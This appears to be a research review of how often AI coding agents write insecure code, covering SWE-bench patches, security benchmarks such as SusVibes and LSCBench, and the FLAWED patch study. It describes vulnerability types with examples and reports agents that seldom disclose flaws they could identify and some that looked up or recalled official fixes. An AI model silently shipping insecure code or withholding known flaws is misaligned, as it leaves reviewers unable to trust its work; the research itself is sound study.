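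The inspection also relied on the assumption that an attacker could get input to the function in question. A finding stayed if the code did not adequately check that input. A weak hash function stayed if it protected a secret, but not if the program only used it to label content. A "confirmed" vulnerability is therefore code that a person judged unsafe under that assumption, without an actual attack to prove it.

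### Rates per issue

Llama 3.3 and the small OpenAI model GPT-5.4 nano worked without tools. The four agents' patches came from public SWE-bench submissions, which exist only for the 2,294 test issues. The larger set adds about 19,000 issues that the benchmark's creators collected for training models.

| Who wrote the patches | Issues | Confirmed vulnerabilities | Issues affected | Affected per 1,000 issues |
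|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 | 21,294 | 135 | 131 | 6.2 |
| Developers | 21,294 | 12 | 12 | 0.6 |
| OpenHands | 2,294 | 44 | 11 | 4.8 |
| Llama 3.3 | 2,294 | 9 | 8 | 3.5 |
| SWE-agent | 2,294 | 4 | 4 | 1.7 |
| AutoCodeRover | 2,294 | 3 | 3 | 1.3 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 2,294 | 3 | 3 | 1.3 |
| HoneyComb | 2,294 | 2 | 2 | 0.9 |
| Developers | 2,294 | 2 | 2 | 0.9 |

If a company merged 10,000 patches without any review, these rates would mean about 48 insecure ones from OpenHands and nine from developers.

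The first version of the paper is best known for its claim that a model introduced "nearly 9x" more vulnerabilities than developers. That figure compared 185 uninspected findings for the model with 20 for developers. It covers Llama 3.3 on its own and does not measure agents. After inspection, the ratio is about 11 to 1 on all the issues, but only 9 to 2 on the test issues.

The set-up may also partly explain Llama's rate. The model received the files that the reference patch changes and had to rewrite them in full, so it produced an average of more than 2,000 lines of Python per issue. Rewriting whole files can damage safe code that the fix did not need to change.

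Sajadi and colleagues do not compare the agents with the developers statistically, because the counts are so small. A rough calculation suggests that only OpenHands stands out. If it and the developers were equally likely to introduce a vulnerability, their 13 affected issues would split at least as unevenly as 11 to 2 only about 2% of the time. This slightly overstates the evidence, because OpenHands was singled out as the worst of four agents. The other three each differ from the developers by at most two issues, which could easily be chance.

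The rates also cover every patch, whether or not it resolved the issue. OpenHands resolved 29% of the test issues, so most of its patches would have failed the functional tests. The rate among patches that a project might merge could be higher or lower.

### The most common weaknesses

Four types of weakness dominate Llama's patches across the full set of issues. A tool can give one finding several labels, so the counts overlap.

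| Weakness | What goes wrong | Llama 3.3 | Developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command injection (CWE-78) | The program puts outside input into a command for the operating system, so an attacker can add commands | 79 | 4 |
| Eval injection (CWE-95) | The program runs a piece of text as code, and an attacker can influence the text | 39 | 1 |
| Insecure deserialization (CWE-502) | The program loads stored data in a format that can trigger code when opened | 17 | 2 |
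| Path traversal (CWE-22) | A file name such as "../../passwords" leads the program out of the folder it should stay in | 14 | 3 |

OpenHands had a similar pattern, with ten cases of command injection, eight of eval injection and six of insecure deserialization.

One example of eval injection is in Qiskit, a library for programming quantum computers. Users can supply formulas as text, and the developers' code strictly cleans that text before using it. Llama's patch instead passed it to Python's "eval" function, which runs whatever it receives, so anyone who could supply a formula could run any code.

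Other insecure patches replaced a project's safe component with something simpler. One issue was a request for better password hashing. Websites store a hash of each password, a scrambled version that is hard to reverse, so that a thief who copies the database still has to guess the passwords. The project already used Argon2, which is deliberately slow to compute, so guessing takes a long time. Llama could have upgraded it, but wrote a new hasher based on SHA-256, which is fast. It also added a password check that used MD5, an even weaker function. Users would still have been able to log in, so an ordinary test would have passed.

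OpenHands similarly introduced a vulnerability in its patch for a Django issue. When Django checked a form against a uniqueness rule that specified a sort order, it put the sorting keyword "DESC" in a part of the database query where it isn't allowed, and the query failed. The developers' fix removes the sort order first. OpenHands's patch instead bypasses the layer that normally builds Django's queries and assembles the query itself. It handles the values safely but inserts the field names directly into the query text, which allows SQL injection through a malicious field name.

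The danger depends on where the field names come from. In most Django projects, programmers write them, not visitors to the website. The patch becomes exploitable when an application builds such expressions from a visitor's input, which is the kind of case assumed in the inspection. Either way, the patch is a worse design than the developers' fix.

### Why three issues account for most of OpenHands' findings

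Of the 44 vulnerabilities in OpenHands' patches, 35 come from three issues, two in Django and one in pytest. In these cases the agent rewrote files extensively or rebuilt existing core parts of the software. Its patch for one of the Django issues was more than 500,000 lines long, whereas the median reference patch in SWE-bench changes about 15 lines.

A patch of that size gives the tools far more code to flag. It also makes the tools more likely to agree, because two tools need only report the vulnerability somewhere in the same file. The number of affected issues is therefore a better measure of OpenHands' risk than the number of vulnerabilities. A limit on patch size would have stopped at least the largest patch.

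Many of the agent's other findings were in extra files. Of the 195 findings that survived the vote, 75 were in packages or tool files that OpenHands had left in the repository, 35 were in scripts for reproducing the bug, and 12 were in tests. The researchers excluded all of these findings, though a careless maintainer might still merge some of the files.

The first version of the paper suggested that OpenHands did worse because it gave its model more freedom, including to run commands and create scripts. The latest version withdraws that explanation because the agents differ in many other ways and so few issues are involved. SWE-agent can also run commands, and it had only four affected issues.

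### Which fixes carry more risk

The most consistent warning sign is the number of files a patch changes:

| Who wrote the patches | Files changed, insecure patches | Files changed, all patches |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 | 1.7 | 1.3 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| OpenHands | 344.3 | 11.4 |
| SWE-agent | 5.8 | 3.0 |
| AutoCodeRover | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| HoneyComb | 1.5 | 1.5 |

Only the results for Llama and OpenHands are based on more than four affected issues. A few very large patches inflate OpenHands' average, but the difference also holds in a rank-based comparison, which limits the influence of extreme cases. A change spread over several files may require the agent to understand how data passes between them. It also gives the tools more chances to flag something.

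Longer patches were not consistently riskier. Llama's insecure patches contained fewer lines of Python than its average patch (1,741 against 2,218), although the first version of the paper had listed more generated code as a risk factor. *Does Fixing Break Security?* (2026) found the opposite pattern when models repeatedly corrected configuration code, which describes how to set up servers and networks. Steps that made security worse changed 2.6 times as many lines as the others.

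Sajadi and colleagues also suggest that incomplete issue reports may contribute to insecure patches. Of the 101 bug reports behind Llama's insecure patches, 96% described what the software did wrong, but only 65% gave steps to reproduce the problem and 40% stated the expected behaviour. An agent that has to guess what the code should do may well guess wrong about security too. However, the researchers labelled only the issues with insecure patches, so we can't tell whether those reports were less complete than ordinary ones. The few agent cases don't fit the idea either, since all six bug reports that led OpenHands to write insecure code included the expected behaviour and steps to reproduce the problem.

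Code examples allow a comparison because a program could search every issue for them. They appeared in 47% of the issues with insecure Llama patches and 59% of all issues, a real but very weak association. Project size, code complexity and the number of contributors made no measurable difference.

The subject of the issue may matter more than its wording. One Django issue in the test set was a security-related request, and GPT-5.4 nano, SWE-agent and the developers all introduced a vulnerability while handling it. *Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback* (2026) reports that on SusVibes, a benchmark where every task involves security, GPT-5.4 in the OpenCode scaffold passed the functional tests on 93% of tasks and the security tests on 28.5%.

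### What the tools miss

Static analysis is good at finding dangerous code, such as a call to "eval", but much worse at finding that something is missing. *SPLASH* (2026) explains that a missing check often leaves no pattern for a rule to match. For example, an agent might add a page for downloading invoices without checking that the invoice belongs to the person requesting it. Every line looks harmless, yet any customer can read everyone else's invoices. The most common weaknesses in Llama's patches are ones the tools find easily, so the ranking partly reflects what the tools can detect.

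Omissions like this may be common. In *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities*, Bai, Waseem and colleagues (2026) studied agents running GPT-4o mini on security-focused tasks. They confirmed 170 cases where the code passed functional checks but was insecure. The agent had left out a necessary protection in almost half of these cases and had added a new vulnerability in 52.

The tools also miss many flaws of the types they are designed to find. *PyFlow* (2026) reports that Bandit detected 27.8% of 108 real vulnerabilities in Python projects, CodeQL 31.8% and Semgrep 40.7%. The vulnerabilities belonged to six common types, including the four in the table above. The three detection rates add up to about 100%, and a vote requires at least two tools to detect the same vulnerability, so it could have confirmed at most about half of them. If the same applied to SWE-bench patches, the true rates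 for both agents and developers would be at least about twice those in the table.

Running code can reveal vulnerabilities that static analysis misses. In *Beyond Static Guarantees*, Pourleyli, Urmi and Melo (2026) had an AI agent try to exploit 654 Python files that neither Bandit nor Semgrep had flagged. The agent found evidence that 95 of them (14.5%) were exploitable. The most frequently confirmed weaknesses included password hashes that are too quick to compute. The files came from collections of security-sensitive or deliberately vulnerable code, so 14.5% is far too high an estimate for ordinary bug fixes.

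Missed flaws could also change the comparison with developers. Sajadi and colleagues examined 60 of the warnings that only one tool had reported and found six that pointed to newly added insecure code, four of them in developers' patches. The sample is too small for an estimate, but the vote discarded nearly 1,400 warnings about developers' code. If 1% of those were justified, the developers' total would more than double.

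An earlier study, *Evaluating Software Development Agents* (Chen and Jiang, 2024), ran another static analysis tool, SonarQube, on the patches with which ten agents had resolved issues in SWE-bench Verified. SonarQube found no vulnerabilities before or after the patches. At the agents' rates in the table, about 1,660 resolved patches should include between one and eight insecure ones. A less sensitive tool could easily miss so few, so the two studies are compatible. Most agent-written pull requests in *The Quiet Contributions* (2026), a study of live projects, also left security unchanged.

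### Would newer models do better?

No one appears to have repeated the SWE-bench study with the leading models of 2026. OpenHands and AutoCodeRover used the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. GPT-5.4 nano is newer and had only three affected issues, but it is a small model and worked without an agent's tools.

The closest evidence on current models covers one way of introducing flaws, copying them from the surrounding code. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on real C and C++ projects from which a piece of code had been removed. The agents had to write the missing piece from a short description. Each gap was at a place that had once contained a memory-safety flaw, an error such as reading past the end of a stored list. Each of the 20 tasks came in two versions that differed only in whether similar code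 elsewhere in the project was secure.

All five agents, including those running Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, wrote secure code less often when the similar existing code was insecure, with an average gap of 35.4 percentage points. In a second experiment, three of the models built small web applications alongside unrelated ones. When the unrelated applications were insecure, the share of results that were both correct and secure was only about three percentage points lower than when there were no other applications. Existing code seems to have the most influence when it does nearly the same job as the new code.

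These tasks don't provide a rate for ordinary fixes, because the researchers chose places where a flaw was likely. They do show a risk that better models haven't removed and that matters for bug fixing, where agents are supposed to follow a project's conventions. Instructions to match the existing style made the copying worse, while instructions to be careful about security reduced it but didn't stop it.

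When Sun and colleagues asked the agents to review their own insecure code, the agents identified the vulnerability in 69.9% of cases. A separate review might therefore catch many of the flaws that Sajadi and colleagues counted, since nobody had reviewed those patches. *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight leading models on 265 real changes to projects such as Firefox and OpenSSL, each linked to a known vulnerability. The models found between 32.5% and 78.1% of the vulnerabilities, all of which the projects' own reviewers had missed.

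## How often is the code insecure when the task touches security?

On tasks where a programmer once made a security mistake, agents usually make one too. About 80% of the working code from the best agent in the first large test was insecure. For the best agents of September 2026, it was still 57% or 58%. These rates are far higher than for ordinary bug fixes, mainly because the researchers chose tasks where a mistake was likely.

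The benchmarks in this area give each agent two scores. One is the share of tasks where its code passes the functional tests, and the other is the share where it passes the security tests as well. Dividing the second by the first gives the secure share:

Secure share = tasks that pass both sets of tests ÷ tasks that pass the functional tests

This is the number to look at for anyone who merges whatever passes the functional tests.

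### How SusVibes recreates an old mistake

The best-known of these benchmarks is SusVibes, by Zhao and colleagues. Each task is a request for a feature that a project already had. The project's first version of the feature contained a vulnerability, which someone later repaired. The researchers turn the repair into a task in four steps:

1. They go back to the version of the project just before the repair and have an agent delete the feature that contained the flaw.
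2. A second agent looks at the deleted code and writes a request for the missing feature in the style of a GitHub issue. Its instructions forbid it to mention security.
3. A third agent goes through the repaired feature line by line and checks that the request calls for each line or implies it. If something is left over, the process starts again with a larger deletion.
4. The researchers run the tests on three versions of the project. The version without the feature has to fail. The vulnerable version has to pass the functional tests and fail the security tests, which the project added along with the repair. The repaired version has to pass everything.

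Zhao and colleagues narrowed about 20,000 records of repaired vulnerabilities to 186 tasks from 100 Python projects. The tasks cover 79 types of weakness in the CWE catalogue. They involve building a feature instead of correcting one, and a secure solution averages 175 lines, much more than a typical SWE-bench fix.

One task comes from aiohttp-session, a library that keeps track of who has logged in to a website. The agent had to write the code that restores a visitor's saved session, including a setting for how long a session stays valid. SWE-agent with Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote code that stored this limit and read the session's start time but never compared the two. Visitors would notice nothing wrong, but a thief who had copied someone's session cookie months earlier could still use it to enter the account.

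Zhao and colleagues tested 12 combinations of scaffold and model. SWE-agent with Claude 4 Sonnet produced working code most often. Its solutions passed the functional tests on 57.0% of tasks but passed both the functional and security tests on 11.8%, so 79.3% of its working solutions were insecure. The highest rate of passing both was 12.9%, by SWE-agent with Gemini 3 Pro.

Models that solved more tasks did not write more secure code. On the tasks that every model solved, Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest share of secure solutions (30.4%), although it solved the fewest tasks overall. Claude 4 Sonnet had the lowest (18.3%).

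### Reminders and hints

All 12 combinations had received a short instruction to follow good security practice. Zhao and colleagues then gave SWE-agent with Claude 4 Sonnet more specific help:

| Instructions | Working | Working and secure |
|---|---|---|
| General reminder only | 57.0% | 11.8% |
| Reminder, and the agent first picks the likely weaknesses from a list | 50.0% | 14.5% |
| Reminder, and the researchers name the weakness | 55.4% | 15.1% |

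Naming the exact type of weakness improved security by only 3.3 points. Letting the agent choose the types improved it by 2.7 points but reduced the share of working code by 7 points. The agent picked about seven types per task and still missed the relevant one more than a third of the time.

Every row in this table includes a reminder, so the table can't show whether reminders work. *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) tested a reminder directly. The benchmark, LSCBench, has 450 tasks in seven programming languages, based on 150 real vulnerabilities. Its normal instructions don't mention security. With these instructions, six agents wrote working code for 73.6% to 91.3% of the tasks, but Claude Fable 5, which did best at writing code that both worked and was secure, did so for only 25.1%.

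The researchers then reran four of the models with one extra sentence asking for code that was secure and "free of any plausible vulnerabilities". The combined score rose by 15.6 to 21.5 points for three of them, and the share of code that worked changed little. GPT-5.6 Sol's combined score rose from 24.7% to 46.2%, and the share of its working code that was secure rose from about 28% to 53%. DeepSeek-V4-Pro gained only 1.1 points. The extra sentence is worth adding, but nearly half of the best model's working code was still insecure.

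Several of the researchers work for Alibaba, whose model Qwen3.8-Max was used to help build the benchmark and was also tested on it. The model ranked in the middle, so this doesn't seem to have helped it much.

Attacking the code before submitting it also helps a little. In *Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback*, a model wrote small scripts that tried to exploit each function the agent had changed. If a script succeeded, the agent saw the result and revised its patch, for up to five rounds. On SusVibes, this raised four models' combined scores by 3.2 to 5.0 points. GPT-5.4 had the highest average after these repairs, at 25.3%.

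### Which protections agents leave out

LSCBench has enough tasks to show which kinds of flaw agents avoid. These are the results for all six models together, without the reminder:

| Weakness | Working and secure |
|---|---|
| Memory safety, such as writing past the end of a list | 34.3% |
| Unsafe handling of file names and paths | 24.3% |
| Injection of commands or code | 23.9% |
| Unsafe loading of stored data | 19.0% |
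| Missing or wrong access control | 18.3% |
| Poor checking of input | 14.6% |
| Letting an attacker choose which addresses a server contacts | 2.4% |
| Revealing information that should stay private | 0.7% |

The last row amounts to one success in 144 attempts. Wu and colleagues think the order reflects how much an agent has to know about how the software is used. A careful programmer checks the length of a list anyway, and the check sits right next to the code that needs it. But neither the code nor the specification shows which customer data a web page may reveal.

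One task in the middle of the table shows how small the difference between secure and insecure code can be. The agent had to write a Java service that imports archives containing files in YAML, a common text format for settings. Kimi K3 used the YAML library's default loader, tested its work with 33 checks, and passed all 14 hidden functional tests. It failed all four security tests because the default loader lets an uploaded file specify which of the program's classes to load. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol used the same library's safe loader and passed all the tests.

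### Starting where the mistake was made

In SusVibes, the agent works on the project as it stood just before the security fix. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) object in *SecureVibeBench* that the original programmer introduced the flaw earlier, when the code and the assignment were different. They wanted to put agents in that programmer's situation.

This requires finding the change that introduced each flaw, which projects rarely record. Chen and colleagues traced the repaired lines back to changes that might have introduced the flaw, then looked for the one after which an exploit started to work. This confirmed the origin of 254 of the 4,993 vulnerabilities, and 105 of those became tasks. All are memory-safety flaws in C and C++ projects.

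The best agent, SWE-agent with Claude Sonnet 4.5, wrote correct code in 46.7% of the tasks and code that was both correct and secure in 23.8%. So 25 of its 49 correct solutions (51%) were secure. That share looks much better than the 20.7% on SusVibes, but the agent used a newer model, and memory safety is also where agents did best on LSCBench.

The grading was also stricter because it didn't count a correct solution as secure if the static analysis tool Semgrep gave a new warning about it, even when the known exploit failed. Chen and colleagues inspected 120 of the flagged programs and found that about half were harmless, 39% were risky under certain conditions and 11% were definitely vulnerable. The true secure share is therefore probably somewhat above 51%.

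### Scores for newer models

Endor Labs has been running SusVibes tasks on commercial agents since February 2026. It sells security tools, so it stands to gain when code is insecure. The early results below come from its leaderboard, *AI Coding Agent Security Benchmark*. The September results come from Compagna's *Fable 5.1 takes the top spot* (2026) and *GPT-6 Astra on Codex* (2026). The scores exclude fixes that an agent had looked up or remembered, as far as the company's audit could identify them.

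| Date (2026) | Model and scaffold | Working | Working and secure | Secure share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February | Claude 4 Sonnet in SWE-agent | 55.3% | 7.8% | 14% |
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 in Cursor | 84.9% | 11.2% | 13% |
| March | GPT-5.4 in Codex | 63.1% | 21.8% | 35% |
| April | GPT-5.5 in Cursor | 84.9% | 24.0% | 28% |
| By September | GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 67.6% | 20.1% | 30% |
| By September | Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code | 73.7% | 32.4% | 44% |
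| September | GPT-6 Astra in Codex | 82.1% | 34.1% | 42% |
| September | Claude Fable 5.1 in Claude Code | 87.2% | 37.4% | 43% |

The figures for Claude Fable 5.1 correspond to 179 scored tasks. Its code worked in 156 of them and was also secure in 67:

- Working: 156 ÷ 179 = 87.2%
- Working and secure: 67 ÷ 179 = 37.4%
- Secure share: 67 ÷ 156 = 42.9%

That leaves 89 working patches with the flaw still in them. The functional results don't distinguish them from the other 67. Haynes estimates that reading all 156 patches at half an hour each would cost about $7,800 in engineers' time, compared with $672 for running the agent.

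Security has clearly improved since February, though not steadily. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote working code for about as many tasks as the best agents of September, but only 13% of it was secure. Haynes calls the latest rise, from about 30% to 42%, a step change, but Claude Opus 5 had already reached 44%. The top three are indistinguishable with so few tasks, because the margin of error for a result of 67 out of 156 is about eight points in either direction.

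A result from outside Endor Labs suggests that the company's commercial interest has not distorted its scores much. The study that had models attack their own patches also ran GPT-5.4 on SusVibes without that step. Averaged over three scaffolds, 68.8% of the model's solutions worked and 20.3% were also secure, close to the 63.1% and 21.8% that Endor Labs measured for Codex.

### Two lines in the Vyper compiler

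One of the 67 secure solutions repaired the Vyper flaw described earlier, in which the compiled program stored an array's new length too soon. If the array *a* holds one number and a program tries to replace it with a list of *a*'s first, second and third items, the program should stop with an error because the second and third don't exist.

The secure code copies the items before it records the new length. When it tries to read the second item, it compares the item's position with the current length, 1, and stops. If the two lines are swapped, the program records the new length, 3, first. The check on the second item then passes, and the program reads whatever lies beyond the array in memory. The same mistake can also let it write there.

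The project's functional tests don't detect the swap because a test of this feature would normally rearrange an array that already has three items, and both versions give the same result for that. Only someone trying to abuse the compiler, or to protect it, would think to ask for items that don't exist.

Claude Fable 5.1 was the only model on the leaderboard to get this right. It spent about 90 turns reading the compiler before writing anything, then rewrote four functions so that the length came last. But more tool calls or turns didn't always go with higher overall scores. Claude Opus 5 made nearly twice as many tool calls per task as Fable 5.1 and solved fewer tasks securely. On LSCBench, Claude Fable 5 took the fewest turns of the six models and had the highest combined score.

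### How agents copy a flaw from nearby code

An agent that reads the surrounding code carefully may copy its flaws, as in the experiments by Sun and colleagues described in the previous section. Their C and C++ tasks came in pairs that differed only in whether similar code elsewhere in the project had the necessary protection. In one pair, the protection was a check on the size of some data, and the similar code was in a neighbouring file. GPT-5.6 Sol read that file both times but included the check only when the file had one.

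Across all 20 pairs, 91% of GPT-5.6 Sol's solutions were secure when the similar code was secure, compared with 42% when it wasn't. This 49-point gap was the largest among the five models, whose average gap was 35.4 points. A solution counted as working if the project compiled, so these scores depend almost entirely on security.

In their web applications, insecure neighbours lowered the share of correct and secure results by only 3.4 points compared with no neighbours, and secure neighbours raised it by 4.4 points. The gap between secure and insecure neighbours was therefore 7.8 points, which is the figure to compare with 35.4. Copying seems to be strongest when the agent needs the existing code to do its job, as it does in most bug fixes.

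When the researchers asked the agents to review their own insecure code, the agents identified the flaw in 69.9% of cases. They rarely mentioned it without being asked. Claude Opus 5.5 warned about the flaw in 11.8% of its vulnerable solutions and GPT-6 Astra in none. When the researchers asked why the agents had written the code that way, 76.5% of the answers referred to similar, equally vulnerable code elsewhere in the project.

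The researchers asked these questions only about vulnerable code, so the 69.9% doesn't show how often the models would report flaws in secure code. The models' reports would be less useful to a reviewer who had to check many false ones.

This kind of copying may partly explain the low scores on the other benchmarks, where the agent works inside an old version of a vulnerable project. On LSCBench, each vulnerability appears in three tasks of different sizes. Every model did at least as well on security when it rebuilt a whole section of the project as when it filled in a single function. Wu and colleagues suggest that when only a small piece is missing, the surrounding code leads the agent to repeat the original mistake. They also found that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes reproduced the original vulnerable code from memory.

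### Would people have done better?

These benchmarks can't show whether agents write insecure code more often than human programmers do. Zhao and colleagues built SusVibes from features that were insecure when first written, so the original programmers would score zero on security. The programmers who repaired those features would score 100%, but they knew what the problem was. SecureVibeBench puts the agent in the original programmer's position, but it also includes only cases where that programmer introduced a vulnerability.

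An ordinary programmer who had never seen the task could get almost any score. Suppose programmers make a security mistake in 50 of 1,000 sensitive features, and a researcher builds a benchmark from those 50. If the mistakes were mostly random slips, a second programmer would get about 95% of the 50 features right. But if they were mostly in features that most programmers get wrong, the second programmer would fail nearly all of them. Without people attempting the same tasks, a secure share of 43% doesn't show whether agents are better or worse than people.

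### Do the security tests ask too much?

Zhao and colleagues had five software engineers review the security tests for 200 candidate tasks. They found that 6.5% of the tests depended on how the original repair worked, and that another 44% might reject an unusual but secure solution. The engineers rewrote the tests where they could, and the benchmark ended up with 186 tasks. Endor Labs uses a 200-task version but scores only 179 tasks, so it must have left out about 21 as unfair.

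LSCBench should have less of this problem, because five security specialists rewrote the tests so that each one attacks the running program and checks the result. A secure solution should therefore pass even if it is unusual. The shares of secure solutions were still low, so badly written tests can't be the main explanation.

It is harder to say whether an agent should have to meet a requirement that nobody gave it. Home Assistant, a program for controlling household devices, once made its error log available to anyone on the same network. In the SusVibes task based on this flaw, the agent has to provide access to the log but isn't told to require a login. Claude Fable 5.1 noticed that files served in the existing way skip the login check, so it wrote a version that requires a login. The requirement is fair here because a log can contain private data and the rest of the program already had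 a login system.

In other cases only the owner of the software knows the rule. A programmer who wasn't sure which customer details a page may show would ask, but the agents on LSCBench had nobody to ask. That may explain their near-total failure on private information as much as the models themselves do.

### How much the scoring errors matter

The re-evaluation that Compagna described in June could change an agent's score considerably. *GPT-5.5 Sets a New Code Security Record with Cursor, not Codex* (Plate, 2026) gave Cursor with Claude Opus 4.7 a combined score of 22.9% in April, while the June leaderboard lists the same pair at 18.4%.

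The article on GPT-6 Astra gives Claude Fable 5.1 a combined score of 36.9% instead of 37.4%, a difference of one task. For SWE-agent with Claude 4 Sonnet, Zhao and colleagues reported a combined score of 11.8%, while Endor Labs reported 7.8%. They used different sets of tasks, and only Endor Labs removed memorized fixes.

These errors are a good reason to ignore small differences between agents, but they can't explain a 50-point gap between working code and secure code. The known corrections have mostly lowered the security scores.

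### Why ordinary fixes look so much safer

The SWE-bench study in the previous section found confirmed vulnerabilities in about one to five of every 1,000 issues that agents attempted. Here, more than half of the working patches are insecure. Both can be right, because the studies differ in how many of their tasks involve security and in how they look for flaws. Roughly:

Vulnerabilities found = issues × share that touch security × share of those done insecurely × share of flaws the method detects

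If 2% of ordinary issues require a decision that affects security, 1,000 issues would include 20 such decisions. An agent that gets 57% of them wrong, as Claude Fable 5.1 did, would produce about 11 insecure patches. If static analysis confirmed one flaw in five, the study would report about two vulnerabilities per 1,000 issues, which is within the range it found.

Neither assumption is a measurement. The one-in-five figure allows for the limits of static analysis described in the previous section, including the two-tool vote and the tools' seldom detecting missing protections. The SusVibes security tests run the code and look for one known flaw, so they are much more likely than static analysis to detect it.

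The share of issues that touch security makes a big difference:

| Issues that touch security | Insecure patches per 1,000 issues | Confirmed by static analysis |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5.7 | 1.1 |
| 2% | 11.4 | 2.3 |
| 4% | 22.8 | 4.6 |
| 10% | 57 | 11.4 |

The SWE-bench results are consistent with about 1% to 4% of issues touching security. But the calculation probably uses too high a failure rate, because the benchmark tasks are ones that people had already got wrong. If agents mishandled only 20% of ordinary security-related issues, as many as 12% of issues could touch security. On the other hand, the agents in the SWE-bench study ran on older models, which would probably have made more mistakes than Claude Fable 5.1.

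The right rate for a team depends on its work. A team that mostly maintains charts and reports can expect a rate close to the SWE-bench figures, plus the flaws that static analysis misses. For a team that maintains a login system, perhaps 30% of issues touch security. If 20% of the patches for those issues were insecure, the team would get 60 insecure patches in every 1,000. At the benchmark rate of 57%, it would get 171.

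## Can agents repair a vulnerability they are told about?

Agents can usually stop the attack they are shown, but they often leave the underlying flaw in place or break something else. In two academic benchmarks from autumn 2026, the best agents blocked the demonstrated attack in more than 90% of tasks but passed stricter tests in about 60%. On six complicated flaws in widely used software, two leading models produced a clean repair 26% of the time.

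The issues in this section describe the security problem, often with an input that triggers it, whereas agents in the previous section had to foresee a problem that nobody had mentioned.

### What a full repair requires

According to the survey *SoK* (2025), a security patch must fix the vulnerability, add no new one and keep the program's correct behaviour. It is hard to check that the vulnerability is gone, because an attacker may be able to reach the same flaw in several ways.

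A flaw in mruby, a compact version of the Ruby programming language, shows the difficulty. Its compiler translates a program into instructions, which a virtual machine carries out. When a call has 15 or more arguments, the compiler should pack them into a list. In one situation it counted wrongly and left 15 arguments unpacked, so the virtual machine treated an ordinary value as a list and read memory it shouldn't have. The developers corrected the count in the compiler.

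*PatchBench* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which the crash report pointed only to the virtual machine, and an agent made its change there. The agent added a check that the value is a list. This stops the reported crash, which happened when a program changed part of a string, but a similar operation on arrays uses a different routine and still reads the wrong memory. If the value happens to be a list, the check passes and the program silently uses the list's contents as the arguments.

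The usual automatic test replays the known attack, and a patch can pass it without repairing the cause of the vulnerability. Running the project's own tests as well may still miss the problem. According to *Root-Cause-Driven Automated Vulnerability Repair* (2026), two patches can pass all the same checks when only one of them repairs the cause. An expert can usually tell them apart, but doing so is slow.

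### The FLAWED study

The 26% figure comes from *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026), 1Password's summary of its FLAWED ("fix-like artifacts with embedded defects") study. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet tested ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 on vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel, Chrome, the mail server Exim, the messaging software Apache ActiveMQ, Spring AI and Gemini CLI.

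The study used serious flaws disclosed between March and May 2026, which the models were unlikely to have seen in training. It included only flaws whose official fix substantially changed several files, functions or code paths, so the results are little evidence of how well agents repair simple flaws.

Each model worked in three modes: writing a patch in one go, revising it with the help of a validator, or exploring freely. The researchers wrote nine prompts for each flaw, which varied in style, completeness and accuracy. They ran each combination of mode and prompt 20 times, which gives 3 × 9 × 20 = 540 patches per model and flaw, or 6,480 in all. They excluded 400 attempts in which the model seemed to have looked for the official fix.

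Both models graded the remaining 6,080 patches, with the official fix as the standard, and the researchers averaged the grades. 1Password, Underhill (2026), in *1Password Finds AI Security Patches Fail More Than Half the Time*, and TechRadar's *Shock horror* give the results:

| Outcome | Share of patches |
|---|---|
| Repairs the flaw and leaves other behaviour alone | 26.0% |
| Repairs the flaw but wrongly changes other behaviour | 20.1% |
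| Leaves at least one route to the flaw open | 49.3% |
| Repairs the flaw but adds a new one | 2.3% |
| Leaves the flaw and adds a new one | 2.2% |

Only the top row counts as success. Many patches closed the demonstrated route but missed a parallel one. Patches that changed other behaviour might reject valid inputs as well as malicious ones, or alter how the program interprets expressions. Mierczuk and colleagues found the two models more similar than different, but the share of clean repairs varied considerably between flaws.

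The flaw in Spring AI, a toolkit for adding AI features to Java programs, shows how a patch can block an attack without removing its cause. User text could reach an expression evaluator that could run code. Both models often repaired this by escaping certain characters so that the evaluator would treat them as plain text. That may stop the input used in the demonstration, but the evaluator can still run code, and a different input might get through. A sound repair replaces the evaluator with a restricted one that can't run dangerous operations, whatever the user types.

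Such fragile repairs still counted as fixing the flaw, and Underhill reports that they made up about 37.5% of the patches that fixed it. If they were equally common among the clean repairs, about 16% of all patches were both clean and robust.

### How far to trust the 26%

The FLAWED paper's automated grading was unreliable, matching the researchers' own review only 65.9% of the time. That figure comes from the paper itself and is cited in flyingpenguin's *Disinformation Pushed by 1Password* (2026), a hostile blog post.

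The Linux flaw, known as Copy Fail, shows one cause. The kernel's maintainers first repaired it with a change that contained a small counting error, which they corrected in the next commit. The graders received the faulty version as their standard. A separate comparison with the corrected code found the same error in 129 of 400 ChatGPT patches and 119 of 383 Claude patches. The graders had caught the error in 24 of those 248 patches. Counting the other 224 as adding a flaw would raise the share of all patches that add one from 4.5% to roughly 8%. In Chrome, about 40% of the patches with the right overall design moved the flaw elsewhere in the code, and the graders rated many of them clean.

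Other choices made the models look worse. Wheeler's *Finding and Fixing Vulnerabilities Using AI*, a guide from the Open Source Security Foundation, summarizes a review by the security firm Trail of Bits, which found that some prompts told agents to apply the wrong fix or forbade testing, and that the models ran at their default reasoning settings. The review also found that 86% of 3,067 patches blocked the supplied attack, but Trail of Bits says this figure greatly overstates how many patches repaired the vulnerability.

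Neither company is neutral. 1Password sells security products and used the study to launch a research team. Trail of Bits is OpenAI's partner in a project to repair open-source software, and FLAWED criticizes patches from that project. Hussain (2026), in *FLAWED’s Flaws and What This Means for Industry Research*, adds that everyone who wrote FLAWED came to 1Password from Trail of Bits, where Hussain also used to work. Hussain criticizes the paper for arithmetic errors and for describing comments from three industry colleagues as "peer review". 1Password has since acknowledged that its constraints may have limited the agents, and has published all 6,480 patches for others to check.

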